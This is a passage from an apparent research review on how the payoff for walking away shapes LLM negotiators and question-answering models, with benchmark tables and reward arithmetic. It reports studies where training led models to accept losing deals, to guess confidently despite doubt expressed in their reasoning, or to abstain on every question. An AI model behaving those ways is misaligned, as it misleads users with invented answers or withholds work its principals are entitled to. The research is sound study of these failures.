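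In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded more than any other buyer, giving up about 67% of the room it had left below its limit in each round. It also got the worst terms and closed the fewest deals, with 24% of the surplus and agreements in 86% of the cases where a good price existed. As a buyer, o3 obtained 47% of the surplus and closed 98% of those cases. Bergemann and colleagues link Gemini-2.5-Flash's missed deals to its tendency to quit early. Perhaps sellers responded to its quick concessions by holding out for more, and it then reached its limit and left.

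A wrong walk-away payoff can't explain this pattern. Valuing no deal too highly would have made Gemini-2.5-Flash miss good deals but get better terms in the rest, while valuing it too little would have made it accept poor terms but reach deals more often. GPT-4o-mini also erred in both directions. In the merchant version of TERMS-Bench, it walked away from 66% of negotiations and still lost money on about a third of the deals it made. A higher payoff for walking away would have prevented some of these losses but made it miss even more good deals.

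Walking away can also cost more than accepting the deal. In another version, the merchant negotiates repeatedly and pays running costs in every period, whether or not it buys anything. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of these sessions and Grok 4.20 in one of four, while the five strongest models never did.

Some older agents had the opposite problem and didn't leave at all. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that some buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget, kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. If ending without a deal scores 0 and delay isn't penalised, such an agent scores the same as one that quits in the second round, so it has no incentive to recognise a hopeless case.

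### Conceding too much

An agent can respect its limit and close nearly every good deal but still serve its principal badly if it settles close to that limit when the other side would have given more. The table shows part of the TERMS-Bench results, and its last column covers only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Agent | Good deals closed | Share of the surplus in those deals |
|---|---|---|
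| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Simple program that concedes 30% of its remaining room per offer | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% |

Doubao closed the most deals of any model, but its principal would have been better off with Claude Opus 4.6. An agent shouldn't expect to get all of the surplus, since it doesn't know the program's limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible policy for an agent that doesn't know the limit but, unlike the tested models, knows the program's rules and how likely each limit is. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 76% of the surplus that policy would obtain, and GPT-5.5 obtained 67%.

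This is the failure that most clearly persists in strong recent models. If GPT-5.5 had closed every good deal on its usual terms, its overall share of the surplus would have risen only from 60.6% to 61.1%. Nearly all of its remaining shortfall comes from the prices it agreed to.

All 13 models tested in TERMS-Bench obtained less surplus when their opponent's messages reflected whether it was conciliatory or aggressive than when the messages were neutral. Both kinds of opponent followed the same bargaining rules. The informative messages were truthful and never changed the opponent's offers, so an agent could have ignored them and lost nothing. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to agents conceding too much after warm messages and handling pressure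 badly. The effect shrank in all eleven models they retested with real Amazon products, where a public reference price gave the agents something firmer to rely on.

Language models can have accurate information about the other side and still use it poorly. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for its opponent's limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the best policy's. The gap disappeared when the experimenters told it the actual values. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over several issues. Their agents worked out accurately what the other side wanted, but often made concessions on it without getting anything valuable in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

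The tendency to concede goes back at least to 2024 models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game where three players trade coloured chips that each of them values differently. In one version, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the maximum possible gain, about the same as the 59% achieved by groups of people. But people mostly proposed even swaps that benefited themselves, while the models often proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money, sometimes giving five chips for one, although making no trade would have cost nothing. The models also traded early and then lacked the chips for better offers. The group totals don't reveal these bad trades because the agent on the other side benefited.

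### Changing the stated alternative

Most of these experiments keep the value of no deal fixed, often at zero, as the supply-chain study does. They show whether a model rejects deals below one fixed threshold, but not whether its behaviour changes when the principal's alternative improves.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues come close to testing this by varying the buyer's budget from 80% of the seller's cost to 120% of the retail price. Buyers with the lowest budgets won discounts nearly 9 percentage points larger than buyers with the highest. Some of that difference is automatic, since a buyer with $70 can't afford a $100 item without a 30% discount. But buyers with budgets at or above the retail price didn't need a discount, and they tended to accept the first price under their budget, despite instructions to get the lowest one. Some revealed a large budget when the seller asked and then paid more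 than the retail price. They treated the amount they could spend as the amount the item was worth to them, which is the same mistake as basing an agent's reward on its budget.

The merchant version of TERMS-Bench varies the outside option along with other features of the scenario, so its results don't isolate the outside option's effect. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) changed the information that four small OpenAI models received and found no consistent pattern in how they adjusted. GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted, while o4-mini was extremely sensitive to context. Some of the models, o4-mini most of all, also invented alternatives they didn't have.

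A cleaner test would repeat the negotiations and change only the seller's stated outside option, say from 0 to 40 to 60 when there is 100 to divide. The lowest price the agent accepts at the end of the talks should rise by the same amounts. Under the outside option principle, the price that patient bargainers agree on should rise only when the option goes from 40 to 60.

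## What does the reward for no deal teach a negotiator in training?

A prompt can specify the value of no deal for a model that is already trained. In reinforcement learning, that value gradually shifts how much the model demands and how often it fails to reach a deal over thousands of practice negotiations.

### The best demand

Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer have 1 unit of surplus to divide. The agent makes a single demand, a share s, and the buyer accepts with probability 1 − s. A demand of 0.6 therefore closes 40% of the time. The agent's reward is s if the deal closes and e if it doesn't, so on average it gets

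s × (1 − s) + e × s = s × (1 + e − s).

This expression is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 + e and peaks halfway between, so the best demand is (1 + e) / 2. If ending without a deal is really worth 0 to the seller, three choices of e give the following results.

| Reward for no deal | Best demand | Deals closed | Seller's true average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.2275 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
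| +0.3 | 0.65 | 35% | 0.2275 |

Both distortions reduce the seller's average gain by 9%. A manager who tracks the deal rate will like the agent trained at −0.3, and one who tracks profit per sale will like the agent trained at +0.3, so neither figure alone reveals the problem.

In general, if training values no deal at e but its actual value is w, the loss is (e − w)² / 4. As with take-it-or-leave-it offers, the loss grows with the square of the error. An agent trained at e = −1 gives everything away. The formula also means that −0.3 is the right value for a company that loses 0.3 when a sale falls through.

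The buyer in this model can't see whether a delegate is stubborn and doesn't react to e, so any distortion is a loss with no offsetting gain. Most training setups are closer to this case, because the opponent is a fixed model that has no access to the trainee's reward.

The model also gives reason for some caution when comparing results before and after training. Suppose an untrained agent demands only 0.25, which earns the seller 0.1875. Training at e = −0.3 would raise its demand to 0.35 and the seller's gain to 0.2275. The agent would become tougher and more profitable even though the reward still makes it too soft.

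### How GRPO uses a group of attempts

The model above describes where training should end up. How it gets there depends on the algorithm, which in all four of the main studies below is GRPO or a close variant. GRPO, as explained earlier, reinforces the attempts that beat their group's average. The strength of the push depends on each attempt's *advantage*, which Bergemann and colleagues calculate as

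(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so whether a result counts as bad depends on how the other attempts went.

For example, a group of eight attempts might include four that fail, two that close poor deals worth 0.2 each, and two that close good deals worth 0.8 each. The table shows the advantage of each kind of attempt.

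| Reward for no deal | No deal | Cheap deal (0.2) | Good deal (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.88 | **+0.22** | +1.55 |
| 0 | −0.76 | −0.15 | +1.68 |
| +0.3 | −0.43 | **−0.85** | +1.71 |

At e = 0, the cheap deals fall slightly below the average, so training discourages them a little even though they beat no deal. At −0.3, the failures lower the average enough that the cheap deals are above it, and training encourages them. At +0.3, the cheap deals are the worst outcome in the group. Training hardly changes how it treats good deals, so the no-deal reward mainly affects what the model learns about mediocre ones.

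Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, four attempts that close identical deals and four that fail for a reward of 0 get advantages of +1 and −1, whether the deals are worth 0.9 or 0.05. The model is pushed equally strongly towards closing in both cases. If the rewards rank the two outcomes wrongly, training therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction just as strongly when the difference in reward is small.

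*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) assigns 0 to negotiations that end without agreement and has another language model score the rest from 0 to 5. The paper describes the zero as a negative learning signal, but it is one only when other attempts in the group of eight score higher. If all eight get the same reward, as they do when all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

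### Four reward schedules

Researchers were training negotiators this way well before today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people who had to divide a set of items. They trained a model to imitate these negotiations, then had copies of it negotiate with each other for reward. They alternated this with more imitation training to keep the model's language from drifting from human English. The agents trained with reinforcement learning did better against people than those trained only to imitate.

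Researchers still use the game, in which each player has private point values for the items. *IB-RL* (2026) uses a role prompt to tell the agent that no deal yields zero and that a moderate agreement is preferable. It also advises the agent to give up only after repeated failures, or when the other side's demands leave it essentially no value. This advice is sound when no deal is worth zero, but the prompt and the reward both encourage agreement, so it is hard to attribute the result to either one.

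Four studies from 2026 train models on prices or contracts instead.

| Study | Trained agent | Good deal | No deal | Losing deal | Offer beyond own limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Buyer or seller | Share of the surplus, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | No direct penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | Buyer | Share of the surplus, 0 to 1 | 0 | Negative, down to −1 | −1 |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | Seller facing three buyers | Share of the gap between cost and list price, 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
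| Tabacof and Joglekar | Seller | 0 for the worst feasible contract, 1 for the best | −0.3 | None possible | Not applicable |

The table leaves out the points for correct formatting. The first three schedules correspond to e = 0 in the model above and differ mainly in how they treat deals and offers beyond the agent's limit.

Liu and colleagues' penalty for a losing purchase is flat whenever no acceptable price exists, although they describe it as graded. Suppose the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $60. The environment never lets the seller go below cost, so the lowest possible price is $60, which scores (50 − 60) / 10 = −1. A price of $70 would score −2, but the researchers set a minimum reward of −1, so overpaying by $20 is penalized no more than overpaying by $10.

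### When a losing deal costs nothing

Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted against itself, then used reinforcement learning as the models bargained against GPT-4.1. They tested each version on 400 cases with a price acceptable to both sides and 400 without one, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

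| | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14B seller against GPT-4.1, acceptable price exists** | | | |
| Deals closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Share of the surplus in those deals | 39.4% | 51–68% | 40.2% |
| **8B seller, no acceptable price exists** | | | |
| Losing deals with GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| Losing deals with o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

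(The range of 51–68% covers the trained sellers of both sizes across all price levels.)

Imitation learning made the 14B seller hold out for good terms, and reinforcement learning reversed this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. An agent can earn something by closing a deal but never by walking away, so training favours closing. They use this explanation for two separate results, but it fits one much better than the other.

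When an acceptable price exists, pushing to close isn't obviously a fault. After imitation, the 14B seller got at most 68% of the surplus in 49.3% of cases, an average of at most 0.34 of the surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it got 40.2% in 99.0% of cases, an average of 0.40. The seller lost the gains in surplus per sale that it had made through imitation, but its principal was better off, because the sales it had been missing were worth making at a lower price.

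The 8B buyer's result is harder to explain. Against GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the surplus from 22.4% to 40.8%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.4%. The buyer closed no more deals than it had after imitation, so its average gain fell by at least half. A reward based on surplus can't favour that change, whatever value it assigns to no deal.

The training may have worked badly, or other parts of the reward may have interfered. Half a point depends on two consistency checks. The agent must not accept a deal worse than one it has already rejected, and it must not propose terms worse than those the other side has already turned down. Failing one check lowers the reward by 0.25, as much as losing a quarter of the surplus would. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer has almost no chance of failing either check.

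The results for cases without an acceptable price fit the researchers' diagnosis better. In these cases the model should always walk away, but a losing deal scores no worse. Suppose the model walks away in seven of eight attempts and signs a losing deal in the other, with flawless form in all eight. The attempts all score the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from its mistake. But in the other cases, about two-thirds of the total, it keeps learning that closing a deal is rewarded. The habit of closing probably spread from those cases, where it helps, to the ones without an acceptable price.

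The percentages are based on small counts. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller signed losing deals in 16 of 400 cases before training, 1 after imitation and 26 after reinforcement learning. The increase from 1 to 26 is far too large to be chance. The increase from 16 to 26 could be chance, so the evidence that reinforcement learning undid the benefit of imitation is stronger than the evidence that it left the model worse than before training.

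The 14B seller, trained with the same reward, signed losing deals in at most 0.25% of cases at any stage. The flaw in the reward removes a safeguard, but a model that already keeps to its limit may not need it. Bergemann and colleagues tested only two sizes, so they can't tell whether the larger model's resilience comes from its size or its earlier training.

In their setup, the software also forces the agent to quit any negotiation that outgrows the 16,000 tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in training. It then sets the agent's entire reward to 0, including the points for good form. Treated as an ordinary attempt, this would teach the model that quitting a long negotiation is terrible. The researchers avoid that by recording the forced exit as a special token that the model never produces, which reduces the effect on its behaviour to almost nothing.

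### When going beyond the limit costs a full point

If one attempt in eight breaks the agent's limit and scores −1, while the other seven walk away and score 0, the advantages are −2.65 for the violation and +0.38 for each walk-away. Training therefore pushes the model strongly away from the violation and mildly towards walking away. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer with such a penalty and no imitation stage, over 60 rounds of 512 practice negotiations each.

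The penalty cut offers above budget to almost zero within the first few rounds. On products held out from training, the share of negotiations with such offers fell from 10.35% before training to 0.10% after it. The buyer closed 91.99% of the good deals, up from 73.44%, and its reward rose from 0.0126 to 0.7664.

Learning to bargain took longer and went through a slump:

- **Rounds 0–12:** the buyer learns to open with much lower offers, and its reward rises.
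- **Rounds 12–20:** its offers become so low that sellers keep refusing. Conversations get longer, the deal rate reaches its lowest point and the reward stalls.
- **Rounds 20–30:** it opens a little higher and the deals come back.
- **Rounds 30–60:** it lowers its opening offers again, but now argues its case over more turns and still closes about 90% of good deals.

The single-demand model helps to explain the stall. At e = 0, a demand of 0.8 that closes 20% of the time earns 0.16 on average, and so does a demand of 0.2 that closes 80% of the time. An agent's demands can therefore rise a long way before its average reward falls. With a penalty of −0.3 for no deal, the demand of 0.8 would average −0.08 and the demand of 0.2 would average +0.10, so training would presumably leave the deadlock sooner. But it would then move towards a demand that is too low. A developer might avoid both problems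 by starting with a penalty and removing it later, though none of the four studies tried this.

One test product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained model opens at $50, and when the seller counters at $60, it offers its whole budget, which the seller accepts. Under this reward, that purchase scores 0, the same as leaving without the cologne. The trained model opens at $10, raises its offer to $25 and then $30, and buys at that price for a score of 0.79.

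In cases with no acceptable price, the untrained buyer's average reward was −0.438, and training raised it towards 0. Leaving earns a reward of 0, so the buyer had largely learned to leave. These negotiations remained longer than the others, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalize delay.

The trained buyer gives up some deals against stronger opponents. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of the good deals, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91.4%. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much, 0.408 against 0.182. So a reward of zero for no deal doesn't necessarily produce an agent that accepts poor terms just to reach a deal.

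*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, by Liu and several of the same co-authors, gives more evidence for this. The trained seller has too few messages to bargain fully with all three buyers. It also receives the −1 penalty if it breaks the required format or messages a buyer who has already left.

At first, the seller went below cost in about a quarter of the practice negotiations, and its reward averaged about −0.27. It stopped doing so within 12 updates, which raised its reward to about 0, the value of selling nothing. Over the next 18 updates it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. It then learned to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price. Walking away for 0 is therefore an improvement for an agent that often breaks its limit, and becomes disappointing only once the agent can do better.

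The researchers tested the seller on new products, first with the kind of buyers it had trained against and then in an unfamiliar market. That market had five buyers, who chose their own opening offers and had less predictable budgets.

| Seller | Deals closed | Share of the available margin in those deals | Negotiations with a price below cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar buyers** | | | | |
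| Untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 14.8% | −0.151 |
| Trained | 82.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.580 |
| **Unfamiliar buyers** | | | | |
| Untrained | 73.7% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 0.059 |
| Trained | 70.7% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.540 |
| GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning | 95.1% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 0.400 |

With unfamiliar buyers, the trained seller closed slightly fewer deals than its untrained version and far fewer than GPT-5.1. The paper calls this strategic selectivity. It may also be a habit carried over from the training market, where one of three buyers always had a budget at or above the list price, so holding out was usually worthwhile.

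Whether the selectivity benefits the principal depends on how much a lost sale costs. If walking away is truly worth 0, the trained seller is clearly better. GPT-5.1 would do better only if each failed negotiation cost the principal more than about 0.57, over half the gap between cost and list price. That might happen with perishable goods, for example, if the cost figure doesn't already include unsold stock.

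### When every failed sale costs 0.3

In the single-demand model, Tabacof and Joglekar's penalty for no deal would make a seller demand too little, unless its principal really lost as much as the penalty when there was no deal. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They also compared two *learning rates*, which control how much each training update changes the model. The scores below count each failure as −0.3.

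| Model size | Untrained: deals closed, score | Lower rate: deals closed, score | Tripled rate: deals closed, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 93.9%, 0.422 | 90.9%, 0.424 | 94.8%, 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 99.7%, 0.429 | 99.7%, 0.453 | 100.0%, 0.518 |
| 12B | 100.0%, 0.525 | 99.8%, 0.588 | 99.9%, 0.601 |
| 31B | 100.0%, 0.542 | 100.0%, 0.620 | 100.0%, 0.623 |

Three of the four untrained models almost always reached a deal in these tests, so a penalty on failure had very little to correct. They improved by getting better contracts. At the tripled rate, the 31B seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0% before training, and the 12B seller did so in 76.6%, up from 2.4%. If the buyers had accepted these opening terms unchanged, the sellers would have scored around 0.75.

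The sellers therefore became more demanding under a reward that ought to favour caution. This makes sense if they started out far too modest, like the agent that began at 0.25. The penalty may still have stopped them from demanding more, but a deal rate of 100% doesn't show how much more they could have demanded before losing deals. They might have earned more by risking an occasional failure.

The smallest model failed to reach a deal often enough for the penalty to matter. After training at the lower learning rate, it made fewer deals, but their average value rose from 0.469 to 0.496, and its overall score barely changed. If a failure had counted as 0 instead of −0.3, the same negotiations would have raised its score by about 0.010 instead of 0.001. Both gains are small, but the training appears to have had an effect only when a failure counts as 0.

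Another 2.3B seller, trained at ten times the lower rate, shows that a penalty doesn't guarantee agreement either. Its deal rate fell to 87.6%, below the untrained model's, while its average deal rose to 0.582. In failed negotiations, it made counteroffers on 95% of its turns and kept refusing to concede. It scored 0.112 higher than the untrained seller against GPT-5.6-Terra, a relative of the models it had trained with, but showed no improvement against Claude Sonnet 5. Refusing to concede had presumably worked on the training buyers, so the seller rarely received the penalty during training.

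The true cost of failure also affects which of the small sellers a company should choose. On Tabacof and Joglekar's scale, the hard-line seller scores 0.473 and the one trained at the tripled rate 0.460, a difference that could be chance. With failures at 0, the gap widens to about 0.035 in favour of the hard-liner. It disappears when a failure costs about 0.48, and beyond that the more agreeable seller is better. (The hard-liner also leaked fragments of code into 91.6% of its messages, so few companies would want it in any case.)

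### Why the four studies can't settle the question

Comparing the four studies by their reward schedules suggests that a full penalty deters offers beyond the agent's limit. The two studies with this penalty almost eliminated such offers, while a model relapsed in the one without it. These results support the explicit penalty for limit-violating deals that Bergemann and colleagues propose but do not test.

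But the studies also differ in model size, training method and opponents. Bergemann and colleagues' models had 8 or 14 billion weights and learned by imitation first, while the two studies with the penalty used a 30-billion-weight model with no imitation stage. Liu and colleagues' seller was a copy of the buyer before training. Any of these differences could affect how often an agent breaks its limit, and the 14-billion-weight seller kept to its limit without a penalty.

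We can learn even less from the comparison about the reward for walking away, since three of the studies set it to 0. Only Tabacof and Joglekar chose another value, in a game where no contract loses money and both sides are told in their prompts that any deal above their reservation value is better than no deal. They also trained each model only once per learning rate, so they can't measure how much results vary between runs.

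Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the no-deal reward for a language-model negotiator. The closest is *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), which varied whether an agent's reward was selfish or fair and whether its training partner was selfish or fair. All of the agents got 0 if they reached no agreement within 20 messages. After training, they negotiated with people.

Selfish agents that had trained with a selfish partner failed to reach agreement far less often than other selfish agents. According to the paper, this is because an uncompromising partner had exposed them to the consequences of never conceding. Agents with a fair reward rarely failed to agree, whichever partner they had trained with. The effect of a reward of 0 for no deal therefore depends on how often the agent receives it in training. The behavior of the hard-line 2.3B seller is also consistent with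 this, if the buyers it trained with usually gave in.

Deal rates can also hide what an agent gave up to reach agreement. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained models on several negotiation games, first by imitation and then with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In the item-division game, the share of negotiations without a deal fell from 4.5% after imitation to 0.5% after PPO, but the share with zero reward fell only from 4.7% to 2.5%. If every failed negotiation scored zero, the gap between these rates is the share of negotiations that ended in a deal worth nothing to the agent, which rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. When no deal also earns zero reward, the agent has no reason to refuse such a deal.

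A direct test would train separate copies of one model with rewards of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 for no deal, using the same opponents and cases for each. It would repeat each run several times, because a single run can get stuck in a deadlock like the one in rounds 12–20. Some opponents would have to refuse greedy demands, or the agents would seldom receive the no-deal reward. Some cases would need to have no acceptable price, and the penalty for a losing deal would have to be the same for every copy.

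Demands should rise and deal rates should fall as the reward for no deal goes up. The researchers would score all the copies by the principal's true walk-away value, because the copies' own training rewards are on different scales. If that value is 0, the copy trained at 0 should earn the most. The copy trained with a lower value should earn less because it concedes too much, and the one trained with a higher value because it misses worthwhile deals.

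## How much should a model be rewarded for saying "I don't know" or for refusing?

A model that answers questions faces a simpler version of the negotiator's choice. It can answer, or it can walk away by saying that it doesn't know. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong, and *refusal* means declining a request because fulfilling it may do harm. In both cases, the reward for walking away determines how much risk the model should accept.

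### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and a for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. By the acceptance rule, the model should answer only if this exceeds a, which means

p > (a + L) / (1 + L).

| Reward for a wrong answer | Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
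|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% (always guess) |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 75% |
| −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| −1 | −1 | 0% (always guess) |

A penalty of 3 for errors gives the same threshold as a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, because the two schemes differ only in their zero point and units. Penalising errors has no effect if abstaining carries the same penalty, as in the last row.

The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems, such as a machine that sorts letters by postcode and can pass smudged ones to a clerk. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should reject an input when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should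 reject whenever the chance of error is above 25%, which again gives a 75% confidence threshold.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, the system stops giving answers that have a 50–75% chance of being right. Researchers can use this to check whether a trained model follows its reward.

The right value of a depends on what happens after the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model give up partway through its reasoning, treats the reward for abstaining as the value of the fallback. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −3, and a human expert takes over when the model abstains. If the expert is right 95% of the time and the expert's time costs 0.3, abstaining is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the confidence threshold for answering is 87.5%. Without the expert, abstaining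 is worth 0 and the threshold falls to 75%.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores better on average than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

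They also examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent response containing invented facts. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so a walk-away payoff of zero on these tests can influence a model even if its training reward has no explicit term for abstention.

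Incentives aren't the only cause of invented facts, or *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues show that learning to predict text also produces them, even when the text has no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on that text alone should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because of how models are graded.

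A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects a developer's decision to adopt a fix. The fix has a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. The researchers tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. The fix lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a scoring rule with a 50% threshold, the fix improved all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that makes the models more reliable.

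Training that rewards only correct answers has a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others are mathematics and science questions with the information needed to answer them deleted.

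Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Giving the reasoning models more time improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but abstention generally stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

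Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward. In a series of models released at successive stages of training, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The training questions may matter as much as the reward, because a model that practises only on answerable questions never meets one where abstaining is right. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and a small language model with 88% accuracy judged whether each response was an abstention, so small differences between models mean little. (Coding agents face the same choice when a task is impossible, as the next section describes.)

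### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

The obvious remedy is to score abstentions and errors differently. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained some models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and others with −1 for both abstentions and errors. They used GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same question. If one attempt abstains and the others are wrong, the two-valued reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from them, while the three-valued reward favours the abstention.

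On CRAG, a set of factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly before training. Training with the two-valued reward raised correct answers to 60.3%, lowered wrong answers to 39.5%, and practically eliminated abstention. With the three-valued reward, the model answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly.

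Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining, an experiment that has yet to be run with negotiators. The table adds the threshold each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A higher reward produced more abstentions and fewer errors, as expected. Chow's relation gives a rough test of whether the thresholds were right. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 points of abstentions and removed 6.1 points of correct answers, so about 63% of the answers given up would have been right. That is within the 50% to 75% the rule predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 points of abstentions and removed 1.1 points of correct answers, so only about 13% of the answers given up would have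 been right, when the rule predicts 25% to 50%. The model trained at −0.5 was apparently still giving many answers that weren't worth giving even under its own reward. The comparison is approximate because the models were trained separately and their answers also differ.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main score also counts an abstention as 0 and an error as −1. On that scale, the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 37.2 and the more cautious model, trained with +0.5, scores 34.7. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to the principal, they would score 49.2 and 51.6, so no single reward for abstaining is best for every principal.

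*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for errors instead. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with several penalties. The last three columns of the table show the reward per problem that the resulting models would get if the actual penalty for an error were 0, 1 or 10.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 10 |
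|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | **0.89** | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | **0.81** | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | **0.35** |

Among these three, the model whose training penalty matches the actual penalty for errors always earns the most. Across all five training penalties tested, this held for three of the five actual penalties, and for the other two, models trained at neighbouring penalties earned about as much. Training with too low a penalty can lose more than twice as much as training with too high a one. When the actual penalty is 10, using the model trained at 0 loses 0.6 per problem, but when it is 0, using the model trained at 10 loses about 0.26.

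### When abstention takes over

A large penalty can also make training fail. In another experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on over 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

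That was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty. The model trained with an error penalty of 10 would score 0.559 per puzzle even under a penalty of 20, while always abstaining scores 0. The same small model was therefore capable of a better policy, but training didn't find it.

*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can get into this "abstention trap". Early in training, the groups from which a model learns about abstention mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find right answers. The seller that faced three buyers went through a similar phase when it stopped selling below cost but hadn't yet learned to sell at a profit.

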